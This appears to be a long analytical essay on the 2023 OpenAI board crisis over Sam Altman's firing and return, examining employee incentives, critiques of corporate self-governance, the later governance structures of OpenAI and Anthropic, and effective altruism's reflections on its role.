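By Sunday night, though, employees' main question had shifted from whether Altman had done something wrong to whether OpenAI would still exist in a week, and many also had money at stake in the coming share sale. Evidence could have persuaded more of them on Friday, before they had committed themselves in public. The signatories complained that the directors had provided no written evidence despite "many requests for specific facts", so at least some of them had wanted to see it.

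Publishing the memo as it stood could have backfired, because Lightcap, Kwon or Brockman could have disputed its second-hand claims within hours. The board would have done better to give two or three examples it could prove and announce an outside inquiry in the same statement. Shear promised an investigation on Sunday night, but by then it was partly an investigation of the board. Early disclosure would probably have slowed the revolt and made it smaller. It is much less likely that disclosure alone would have kept Altman out, because Microsoft was offering jobs and Murati was working for his return.

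### Which early judgements were wrong

The charge of poor execution has held up well. In March 2025, after reading Hagey's account, Mowshowitz still thought the board had botched the firing tactically (*OpenAI #12*). Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced in board matters.

Later evidence showed that the directors had Sutskever's memo and their own experience of Altman to go on, although some critics within EA concluded that weekend that they had nothing. It also casts doubt on the staff letter, whose signatories wrote that "we all unexpectedly learned of your decision". They included Murati, who had known since the night before, and Sutskever, the twelfth name on the list, who had voted for it.

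Sutskever had approached Toner, and he recalled that D'Angelo was most likely the one who asked him to write the memo. Yet many people also assumed that the directors with EA ties had driven the firing.

The board's defenders made mistakes too. Some assumed such a drastic step must have followed careful planning, and the board had described a "deliberative review process". Murati's and Sutskever's accounts make it hard to believe the planning was careful. Others dismissed reports of talks over Altman's return as spin from his investors. Altman's texts to Murati show the talks were real, since he asked why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

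Mowshowitz was too hopeful about the settlement. He wrote that week that the fight was far from over, because Altman did not obviously control the new board and its directors might still act as a check on him. Less than four months later, those directors declared their full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board.

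## Was it wrong to think a board could restrain the company?

Supporters of the premise critique can acknowledge all of the directors' mistakes. They think that OpenAI's bylaws let the board overrule people it could not do without, and that more skilled directors would have depended on those people just as much. If they are right, the AI safety community made its mistake years before the firing, when some of its members first assumed that a seat on OpenAI's board meant influence over the company.

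### Formal power and effective power

OpenAI's directors never lost their formal power under the bylaws, but a board's effective power depends more on who will back it when others resist. At most companies, shareholders elect the directors, so a chief executive who defies the board also defies the owners. The directors who fired Altman had no such group to back them.

On paper, OpenAI's directors were unusually powerful. According to *Non-profit motives*, an Economist article from November 2023, they chose the board's members, decided when OpenAI had attained AGI, and answered only to themselves. The decision about AGI could have been worth a great deal, because OpenAI had promised that licences for AGI would benefit the nonprofit and humanity rather than investors. Microsoft had no say in these decisions. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said during the crisis that "surprises are bad"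 and called for changes in how OpenAI was governed, Fortune (2023) reported.

The structure shielded the directors from shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that shareholders were the wrong threat to plan for. OpenAI needed scarce talent and huge amounts of computing power. Like most startups, it could not pay for them entirely in cash, so it gave its employees and Microsoft a stake in future profits. These "superstakeholders", in the chapter's term, want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they also control something the company can't run without.

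### Staff, shares and servers

OpenAI's employees were unusually well placed to leave. Workers often have reason to fear a company that takes big risks for profit, because they may lose their jobs if it fails. AI developers had little to fear, since other companies were eager to hire them. One resignation would hardly have hurt OpenAI, but hundreds at once would have left the board with models and almost nobody to run or improve them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the staff letter, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern".

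Employees also stood to lose a rare chance to sell their shares. The day after the firing, Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that a tender offer led by Thrive Capital, in which investors would buy shares from existing holders, was in its final stages but now in doubt. An earlier sale had valued the company at $29 billion, so the new price of about $86 billion would roughly triple the value of an employee's shares. The money had not yet been wired, and Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. Some investors were considering marking their OpenAI shares down to zero.

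The sale resumed after Altman returned. The Information reported that the investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other holders. Divided equally among 770 employees, that would be about $1.3 million each. Actual stakes varied widely, but the average gives an idea of how much people thought they might lose that weekend.

Microsoft had leverage through its servers and its job offer. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from the servers. Microsoft does not appear to have threatened this in November 2023, but the job offer did enough damage on its own. Nadella testified in May 2026 that he had made the offer to stop OpenAI from falling apart and taking Microsoft's investment with it (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder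 Musk*).

The staff did better by threatening to move to Microsoft than they would have done by moving, because their OpenAI shares might then have become worthless. But Microsoft's offer meant that if the threat failed, they would still have a salary, while the board would be left with an empty company.

The venture investors had no vote either, but they could refuse to buy shares or to fund OpenAI later. Most of this pressure reached the board through the staff, who could lose a fortune if a share sale collapsed. The three independent directors had no money of their own at stake in the sale.

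### Would you sign the letter?

To see how these pressures could combine, imagine an employee who can sell her shares for $1 million if Altman returns and expects them to be worth $100,000 if he doesn't. She thinks signing would raise the chance of his return by only 1 in 2,000, since hundreds of other people are deciding too. If she ends up on the losing side, whichever side that is, she also expects missed promotions, smaller share grants and the loss of her colleagues' trust. Suppose these harms are equivalent to losing $100,000.

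| | Few have signed | Most have signed |
|---|---|---|
| Her estimate of the chance that Altman returns | 10% | 90% |
| Expected penalty if she signs | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected penalty if she doesn't | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Expected gain on her shares from her own signature | $450 | $450 |
| Better choice | Don't sign, by $79,550 | Sign, by $80,450 |

Her opinion of Altman barely affects her decision. Suppose she distrusts him so much that she would give up $2 million to keep him out. That outweighs the $900,000 she would gain on her shares if he returned, so she now hopes the letter fails. But her signature has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of deciding the matter, so she puts the expected harm of signing at $550. Once most of her colleagues have signed, refusing costs her about $80,000 more than signing, so she signs.

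The same goes for her shares. They gave her a strong reason to want Altman back, but on their own they made signing worth only $450 to her. The money mattered more because of her colleagues, since an employee who refused to sign would have seemed willing to gamble with everyone else's savings.

Microsoft's offer also lowers how likely Altman's return must seem before an employee should sign. With equal penalties, she should sign once she puts the chance at about 50 percent. If a job at Microsoft cuts the penalty for signing when Altman doesn't return to $20,000, that threshold falls to about 16 percent. This would make early signatures much easier to collect, which would in turn make later ones safer.

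Some evidence suggests that employees reasoned this way. On The TED AI Show, Toner said that people inside the company heard that the only alternative to Altman's immediate return, with a new board of his choosing, was the destruction of OpenAI. She thought some went along because of the tender offer and others because they loved their team or their work. She also said that many were afraid of Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, pointed out that everyone would know who had not signed the employee letter, and that Sutskever's signature suggested Altman was going to win.

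Toner has an obvious interest in explaining the letter this way, and many employees surely did want Altman back. But about 500 people had signed by the time the letter became public, so anyone who decided after that was in the right-hand column of the table. The final count of about 97 percent is good evidence that the staff would act together, but much weaker evidence of how many thought the board was wrong.

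The example supports the premise critique less clearly than it may seem to, because the same employees with the same shares could settle into either of two stable outcomes, with almost nobody signing or almost everybody. Which one results depends on what people expect in the first hours, and a board that explained itself well then might have changed those expectations.

### The case against self-governance

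Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* that they had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI's approach to self-governance could be a model for responsible AI development. They argued that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely and ethically, it was OpenAI, but that self-governance there "didn't work". They concluded from this that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". In their view, profit might sometimes align with the public good, but nobody should assume that it always would, so governments had to begin building effective regulation now.

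The word "reliably" is important in Toner and McCauley's claim. They could accept that a board might restrain a company for years, or win some disputes, and still think it a poor safeguard if it fails when the stakes are highest. This modest version of the claim fits the events of 2023 well.

Toner and McCauley's premise that OpenAI was the most promising case is easier to attack. OpenAI had an exceptionally strong charter, but it also had a half-empty board, a single dominant supplier of computing power and a staff about to sell shares at a record price. It may have been close to the best case for a board's formal power, but one of the worst for the board's ability to use it. A company that paid its staff mainly in salary and bought computing power from several suppliers would be a fairer test, although it might struggle to keep up with its rivals. Toner and McCauley also had a personal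 reason to conclude that the structure was bound to fail, since their own mistakes would then matter less.

The legal scholars Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) had reached a similar view within a week of Altman's return. In *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, they called the hope of meaningful self-regulation through "clever corporate forms" a "chimera". They thought a company that wanted both safety and sales would find commercial pressure hard to resist for long. They argued that the firing had nearly made things worse by the board's own standards, because it almost moved Altman from a company with some checks on him to one that would encourage him to release models as fast as possible. They expected talented people to gradually leave any company whose board might think the company's destruction was consistent with its mission.

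Lostri and colleagues compared AI with cybersecurity to show where voluntary restraint leads. For decades the US government relied on voluntary frameworks while technology companies shipped insecure products, because slowing down to improve security wasn't profitable. The Biden administration eventually called for software makers to bear more responsibility. Lostri and colleagues claimed only that if society wanted to slow AI down, companies would not do it on their own. They left open what AI regulation should look like, and even whether it was a good idea overall.

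Part of their account now looks wrong. They assumed the board had fired Altman for moving too fast, and gave weight to the report that a letter about Q*, the mathematical reasoning project, had alarmed the directors. Toner told the Cognitive Revolution podcast in 2025 that this story was "totally false" and that the board never received such a letter. The argument about who holds power still holds, because it depends on who won, not on why the fight began. But it is harder to describe the staff as choosing profit over safety when nobody had told them clearly what the dispute was about.

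### Tallarita's five lessons

Roberto Tallarita, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard Law School, set out a more detailed version of the argument in December 2023. Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, drew five lessons from the crisis, which Board Agenda summarised:

1. A company that is serious about a social purpose can't rely on traditional corporate governance. It has to limit the power of both its investors and its executives.
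2. Even a creative structure will struggle to contain the profit motive. Tallarita thought a watertight design might be possible, but that nobody had yet produced one.
3. Independence is not enough. Directors also need a positive reason to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions or suitable incentives.
4. It may work better to make safety profitable than to fight the profit motive.
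5. AI companies should take great care over who sits on their boards, and look for "cognitive distance", meaning directors who see the risks differently from the people building the technology. Tallarita suspected that the old board had too many AI experts for this, and that the businesspeople who replaced them might be no better.

The second lesson draws on what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". In their example, a bidder offers to buy a public company with many small shareholders and raise its profits by dropping its social commitments. Each shareholder knows that their own choice won't decide the outcome, so even those who care about the commitments sell. The directors expect this and drop the commitments themselves to avoid a takeover. OpenAI had no public shareholders for a bidder to approach, but an employee deciding on Monday morning whether to sign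 the staff letter against the board was in much the same position as Hart and Zingales's shareholder.

Tallarita also saw a way around any restriction that a company places on itself. Matteo Gatti's 2024 review of the article for Jotwell, an online law journal, highlighted the point that another firm can hire the company's employees and put them to work "free from these constraints". Microsoft could in effect have bought OpenAI this way without paying OpenAI's shareholders. Tallarita expected that even if someone wrote a perfect contract ruling out the pursuit of profit, investors would put their money into less restricted companies.

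The third lesson raises a different problem. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024) asked who would make sure that a fully protected board kept to its mission. If nobody can pressure a board, nobody can correct it either. So it would have been unsafe to give some boards the power that OpenAI's directors lacked in November 2023.

Corporate governance works by giving someone the final say when something unforeseen happens. Besides giving the five lessons, Tallarita warned that a board's right to shut down an AI is useless if the AI has already become uncontrollable. He therefore wanted governments to take over the management of catastrophic risk, with legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation. He still thought good corporate governance could help in the meantime, whereas the strictest premise critics think the quality of the board hardly matters.

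### Altman's own remark

Altman agreed with part of the critique. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Sam Altman*), Fridman asked whether he trusted himself with the power that would come from building AGI first. Altman answered that no one person should have total control over OpenAI or AGI. He conceded that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice, it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure". He defended fighting the board but admitted that it was now harder to claim the directors could simply fire him. He said he still did not want a controlling vote, and that governments needed to set the rules.

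Musk's lawyers played the clip to the jury in May 2026. When OpenAI's own lawyer questioned him afterwards, Altman pointed out that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed the new board. That is true, and it shows the gap between formal and effective power better than the original remark did, because the directors approved each step of their own defeat in a valid vote.

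Elsewhere in the interview, Altman described the first day in a way that complicates the premise critique. He said he had accepted the firing very quickly, was already excited about starting a small AGI research effort, and had not considered that anyone might reverse the decision. Late on Friday, OpenAI's executives told him they would fight the decision, and on Saturday morning two directors called to ask whether he would discuss coming back.

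If this account is accurate, the revolt began with a few executives, days before Microsoft's offer to the whole staff, and some directors were wavering within a day. But Altman had reason to present himself as a reluctant participant, and McCauley testified that she had heard he was calling employees about a coup. His plan for a new research effort suggests that OpenAI might still have lost many researchers if the board had been firmer, though more slowly.

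### Boards that have won

OpenAI's crisis is one case, so it can't show that every board would fail. Directors and investors have pushed out famous founders before. Apple's board sided against Steve Jobs in 1985, and Uber's large investors forced out Travis Kalanick in 2017. OpenAI's investors, however, wanted Sam Altman back.

Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with more than 30,000 employees, is a more useful comparison because it went through a similar fight twice. In June 2014 its board fired the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, a member of the founding family, for not giving directors information they had asked for. Employees walked out, customers boycotted the stores and many suppliers refused to fill orders. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and nearly went bankrupt. Demoulas and his sisters then paid $1.6 billion to buy out the relatives who had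 removed him, and he returned as chief executive.

By 2025 the sisters had put three outside directors on the five-member board, and Demoulas was resisting oversight again. That spring the three directors heard rumours that his chief lieutenants were preparing another walkout. They suspended him and the lieutenants while a law firm investigated, then fired him after mediation failed. His supporters ran a public campaign against the directors, who did not give way. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Arthur T. Demoulas*, the Delaware judge (Laster, 2026) upheld both the suspension and the firing, and found that the directors had acted in good faith.

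Market Basket is good evidence for the execution critique. An earlier board lost to the chief executive, but a later one that expected a walkout beat him. The later board also had advantages that OpenAI's directors lacked. The sisters, who together held a majority of the votes, were on its side. No other company was ready to hire the 30,000 grocery workers, whereas Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff. The directors could suspend the lieutenants and keep the stores open, while OpenAI's board needed Murati and the other executives to run the company. The case shows that a board can survive a popular chief executive's revolt, but not that OpenAI's board could have.

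The clearest test would be a second attempt to remove the chief executive of a leading AI company, by directors who had their evidence ready, a successor in place and the support of some senior staff. If they still lost, it would be hard to keep blaming the OpenAI board's defeat on poor execution. The strict claim that a board cannot restrain such a company would be wrong if the directors won even though employees held valuable shares and had job offers from a rich partner.

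More evidence about 2023 could also emerge. Records of when each person signed the employee letter would show how many signed before they knew about Microsoft's offer. If new employees with few shares signed as readily as those with millions at stake, the share sale would be a weaker explanation. Internal documents from Microsoft and Thrive Capital might show whether either would have worked with another chief executive named by the board on the Friday.

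The timing of the sale divides the two critiques in the same way. Mowshowitz thought it was a blunder to fire Altman while the tender offer was open, and employees would have had less to lose if the board had waited for it to close. But OpenAI has since moved towards holding such sales more often, so a future board might always have another sale approaching.

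## How should a safety board be built after OpenAI?

Some people who studied the OpenAI board's defeat wanted better safety boards, and others wanted companies to abandon them. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept theirs, in very different forms. How well such a board would do in another conflict depends mostly on who appoints the directors, what they can veto, what information they receive, whether staff or investors can undo their decisions, and who holds them to account.

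### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

After Altman's return, the new directors left the nonprofit in charge and, in May 2024, set up a Safety and Security Committee to review how OpenAI develops and releases its models. Altman was one of its first members, so he helped oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. From then on, the company's leaders were to brief the committee on safety tests of major models, and it could delay a release until they dealt with its concerns.

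OpenAI once planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped the plan in 2025 after a public campaign and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Since the restructuring that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has owned 26 percent of the new public benefit corporation, according to *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*, a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard. The foundation also appoints all of the corporation's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

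The Foundation has a great deal of formal power because it can choose the corporation's whole board, which a shareholder with 26 percent normally could not do. But that power would be hard to use because nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board. If the corporation made a reckless decision, most of them would have to overrule themselves. Kolter was an exception when the restructuring took effect, because he sat only on the Foundation's board. Gioino wrote that Altman had selected the current board, though the old directors formally appointed its first new members.

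The committee could also lack information it needs, as the old board did, because it relies on management's briefings and can't veto a release over a problem it never hears about.

The attorneys general may matter more than the committee. OpenAI promised them that it would put safety and security before financial considerations, so officials outside the company have specific commitments to enforce. But the attorneys general could also agree to loosen the terms. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked them to. He was less troubled that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the Foundation kept its veto.

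### Anthropic's trust and its five kinds of share

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, two months before the crisis, so the trust was not a response to it. The trustees elect a majority of the company's directors and are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale closed on November 20. The structure described in the filing is now in force.

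Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock, which largely separate votes from money:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
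| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so in practice the founders choose them. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use their share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic warned Class A investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

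That warning may protect against investors less than it seems to. Microsoft and Thrive Capital also had no votes at OpenAI in 2023, and they still helped to defeat the board.

Anthropic's suppliers could have similar leverage. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, both without general voting rights. Five of the seven companies that bought shares privately alongside the public sale already provide Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. Suppliers' contracts also govern when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner cautioned that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Anthropic can also play its several suppliers off against one another, whereas OpenAI in 2023 depended on Microsoft.

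Money could constrain the board more than any one supplier. Anthropic has committed roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 2026. The company kept about $117 billion from the share sales, so it could pay for a while without new revenue. But directors who held back a major model for a long time would have to explain how the company would pay those bills.

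### Doubts about the trust

The trust is entitled to choose a narrow majority of the board, but a vacancy left it without one for part of 2026. In early October the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, pointed out that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. OpenAI's directors had also weakened their board by leaving seats empty before they fired Altman.

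Even with all four seats filled, the trust's directors would lose their majority if one of them changed sides, as Sutskever did. The trustees could then remove that director and elect another. They don't sit on the board, so they may be less exposed to pressure from colleagues. But finding a replacement would take time, and, according to Zinner, one of the four seats needs an additional approval.

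The trustees have also drawn criticism. Neil Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. The fifth position was vacant at the time of the filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Tallarita might count this in its favour, since he wanted overseers who see the risks differently from the people building the technology. But these trustees would probably need someone else to tell them that a model was dangerous.

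Mowshowitz also read the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, this is the most important difference from OpenAI, whose staff had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision. Anthropic's staff, with the founders, could do it by voting. A vote would be more orderly, and employees who cared about safety might use it to defend the trust. But at OpenAI, two co-founders, Altman and Brockman, defeated the board with the staff's help, and Anthropic's rules would give the same two groups a formal way to do that.

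Outsiders also have trouble judging what the trust can do. In early October, neither the trust's agreement nor a voting agreement that might limit its choice of directors was public. loops wanted Anthropic to publish both and thought it might do so as part of going public. The trust must get advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that its directors can try to stop them. But according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Their main power is choosing directors. They also choose their own successors, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

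### The case against mission guardians

Fried and Reiter make the most developed argument that companies should be wary of this kind of board. They call its members "self-appointed mission guardians," meaning people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and who pick their own successors. They argue that such guardians can harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what the mission requires.

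Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that independent directors would protect Ben & Jerry's social mission and choose their own successors. For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several US states sold Unilever investments in response, and Unilever's market value soon fell by almost $10 billion. In 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by giving the Israeli company permanent rights to the business there, so the directors ended up entrenching the sales they had tried to stop. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025.

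Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. He told Gioino that the directors thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe company, and that Altman is still there while the directors who cared about safety have left, along with many researchers who shared that concern.

This assumes that the directors would have kept their influence if they had done nothing, but Altman was already trying to remove Toner. The firing may only have hastened their defeat. The evidence is also thin, since Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have given guardians this power, including an ice cream company. Hershey and Novo Nordisk also answer to foundations or trusts, but Fried and Reiter exclude them because those bodies exist to make money for their beneficiaries, so their interests largely match those of other investors.

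Before Anthropic went public, Fried preferred its design because a large enough majority of investors could dissolve the trust and remove the directors it had chosen. He called this power a "kill switch" and expected it to keep the trustees moderate, because they would back down if investors strongly objected.

Whether a safety board should be able to harm investors depends on what the board is for. If its job is to nudge a company towards caution year after year, a board that compromises will probably last longer and achieve more. If its job is to stop one catastrophic release that investors badly want, a board that cannot harm them would fail when it was needed. Many people in the AI safety community care most about the second case, so they see little value in such a board.

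Sutskever and Murati have each since founded an AI company without installing guardians. Seeing OpenAI's board fail may have influenced them, though founders have other reasons for not wanting anyone above them. Fried and Reiter concluded that regulators should not count on most companies to install guardians voluntarily. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, the law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose legally requiring AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. A company could not then abolish an inconvenient committee, and its rivals could not gain an advantage by not having one. But the requirement would not make employees side with the committee in a dispute.

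### Boards that answer to the public

Others accept that directors may need to overrule a company and ask what would give them the right to do so. Soon after the crisis, the political philosophers Landemore and Tasioulas argued in *We need to democratize AI* that Altman's supporters had "steamrolled" the old board so easily in part because it lacked legitimacy, which they defined as the authority to issue binding orders. Four people had made a decision that affected everyone else and explained it only vaguely. Landemore and Tasioulas took no position on whether the decision was right.

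They wanted AI companies to be accountable through citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public, usually chosen by lot, study and deliberate on a question. They also described a more basic requirement that decision-makers give reasons for their decisions, which a company could adopt right away. If OpenAI's bylaws had required the directors to give staff written reasons within a day of dismissing a chief executive, they would have had to prepare an explanation before they acted.

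A citizens' assembly could not have run the firing, which depended on secrecy and took place over a few days. It could choose some of the directors, or decide in advance which risks should stop a release. Employees might then hesitate to call the board illegitimate, but they would still have the same financial reasons to side with a popular chief executive. No leading AI company has given such an assembly binding power over its board, so nobody knows how much public backing would help.

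### If 2023 happened again

| | OpenAI in 2023 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors? | The directors themselves | The Foundation, run mostly by the same people | The trust appoints four and the founders, in effect, three |
| What can they veto? | Anything, by majority vote | The same, and the safety committee has its own veto over safety decisions | Anything a board majority can stop; the trustees have no direct control of management |
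| What information do they get? | Mostly what executives told them | Management's briefings on safety tests | The trust gets notice of certain major actions |
| Who could undo a decision? | Staff and Microsoft, by leaving and hiring | Staff and a rival employer, in the same way | Staff, in the same way, or with the founders by vote |
| Who holds them to account? | Nobody with a formal role inside the company | Two attorneys general, on specific promises | The trustees, who choose their own successors |

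If OpenAI's directors again decided that their chief executive was misleading them, the company's committee could hold up a model while they investigated, an option short of dismissal that the 2023 board never used. In the same situation at Anthropic, the four trust directors could fire the chief executive, Amodei, and the founders could not remove those four in an ordinary shareholder vote. That is an improvement on paper. But when Market Basket's directors defeated their chief executive, they had the support of the majority shareholders. Amodei is one of the founders who hold the majority of the general vote, so the holders of the largest block of votes might oppose a board that fired him.

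Neither design does much about the threat of a mass resignation, and neither company has had a public fight of that kind under its new rules. Fried thought other companies might copy Anthropic if its arrangement worked for 10 or 15 years. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) proposed checking whether the people with authority to pause a release still have it after the company misses a revenue target, a test that could come much sooner.

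## What did the community conclude about its own conduct?

Ten days after Altman's return, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked in Salter's *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (2023) on the Effective Altruism Forum what lessons people were drawing from the crisis. Dai was unsure whether EA should "play politics harder/better", play less politics and be more principled, or generally stick to principle but get better at politics for the times when it had no choice. Dai also thought EA might have been in a weak position and done about as well as anyone could expect.

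### The charges

Dai thought EA had already tried to play politics with Altman and had done it badly. It had given him money and credibility in exchange for a board seat, without good reason to trust him. Its members had then mostly avoided criticising him or OpenAI in public and, as far as Dai could tell, in private. Toner had even apologised to OpenAI for mild criticism in an academic paper. Finally, the directors had fired Altman without warning him or giving him a chance to justify himself.

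The last charge is the best supported, since WilmerHale later reached much the same conclusion. The charge of silence is harder to judge, because Toner had publicly criticized OpenAI in a paper while serving on its board. Dai also wrote as if EA had acted as a single body, although Sutskever and D'Angelo also voted for the firing and neither represented the movement.

Still, the silence may have made the sudden firing harder to defend. Dai suggested that OpenAI should have encouraged past and present employees to criticise it openly, so the public would know why an earlier group had left to found Anthropic. If staff had heard such complaints for years, the board's accusation in November 2023 would have shocked them less.

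### Did Altman give the directors their power?

The most popular reply in Salter's thread came from gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who argued that people had the history backwards. Altman had co-founded OpenAI, helped to fund it, recruited its staff and designed the board's power to fire him. He had also turned down equity he could easily have taken. Someone planning to seize control would hardly have given it away, so the directors had good reason to trust him at first. In gwern's view, Altman was sincere until OpenAI succeeded beyond anyone's expectations. He then regretted giving up control, hid this and tried to take it back. The directors could have done little about it, because they "only ever had the power that Altman gave them".

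Some of this history is open to dispute. Open Philanthropy had itself proposed the 2017 partnership, so the board seat was not simply Altman's idea. Another commenter, RyanCarey, thought Dario Amodei and others had probably helped design the company's structure. He added that Altman had never knowingly given people worried about AI risk a near majority, and that they got one only because other directors left and Sutskever changed his mind. Linch replied that at least one of the three directors who left in 2023 would probably also have opposed removing Toner.

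The case for early good faith still holds despite these objections, since Altman did accept a board that could fire him. But it doesn't explain why the directors were so badly prepared once they had come to distrust him.

Dai accepted much of gwern's history and suggested two reasons why Altman might have given up power in the first place. He may not have trusted his future self and wanted the board to restrain him. Or he may have gained status by looking cautious in OpenAI's early years, and later gained more by racing ahead. Dai thought the directors should have asked themselves this much sooner, and listed what they could then have done:

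- If Altman wanted to restrain himself, they could have discussed it with him openly, asked for stronger safeguards, hired experts in corporate politics and planned for a fight. They could also have asked him to tell the public that he didn't trust himself.
- If he was following status, they could have given speeches and written articles that made caution more rewarding for him.
- EA could have refused to back him and pressed for regulation from outside, or backed him only on the public condition that its members would go on criticising OpenAI.

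The proposal for a public statement looks weak, because Altman had already said that the board should be able to fire him, and his saying so did little to help the directors. Making EA's support conditional on the right to criticize the company publicly is more promising. EA could have used that right for years before any crisis, and would have learned something about any company that refused to grant it.

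Other forum writers doubted that Altman had given anything away. They argued that OpenAI needed EA's approval while it was small, because it brought in recruits and quietened people who might otherwise have called the project reckless. In their view, Altman moved against these allies once ChatGPT had made the company famous and he no longer needed them.

The timing fits, but this reading has trouble explaining why Toner joined the board in 2021, after Open Philanthropy's three-year arrangement had ended. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI accepted limits on profit that made it harder to raise money. By 2023, a sincere change of heart and a planned betrayal would have looked much the same to the board. Either way, the directors mistakenly assumed that Altman's support would last after his interests changed.

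### The comparison with FTX

EA had recently been through another scandal over a founder it had trusted. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud about two weeks before OpenAI's board fired Altman. Bankman-Fried had been EA's most famous supporter and one of its largest donors.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in *A tale of two Sams* (2024) that the evidence against Altman was at least as compelling as the evidence against Bankman-Fried had been before FTX collapsed. He thought EA had been gullible about the AI industry and should now help to stigmatise all of it. He admitted that stigma was crude, but saw no other practical way to slow AI down.

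Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called this "over-learning and institutional scar tissue from FTX". In the discussion of *A tale of two Sams*, he compared Altman with Bill Gates and Elon Musk, cut-throat businessmen people could make deals with as long as they remembered the risk of backstabbing. He argued that working through politics instead wouldn't avoid the problem, because politicians and activists could be just as ruthless. Linch agreed that refusing all contact was unrealistic, but thought Altman was substantially less trustworthy than the average technology executive and expected later evidence to make him look worse.

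Linch's prediction has held up well, since four former colleagues later testified under oath that Altman had been dishonest. But they described what he told colleagues and directors, whereas Bankman-Fried stole billions of dollars from customers. EA's responsibility also differed, because Bankman-Fried belonged to the movement and funded much of its work, while Altman was an outsider it had supported. The comparison is useful as a warning about trusting ambitious founders, but it is little help in judging how bad Altman's conduct was.

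### Effective altruism's reputation

The FTX scandal had damaged EA's standing inside OpenAI before the firing. Dai noted that people at OpenAI had discussed distancing the company from EA after the scandal. The board crisis hurt EA's reputation further because many outsiders took the firing for an EA coup.

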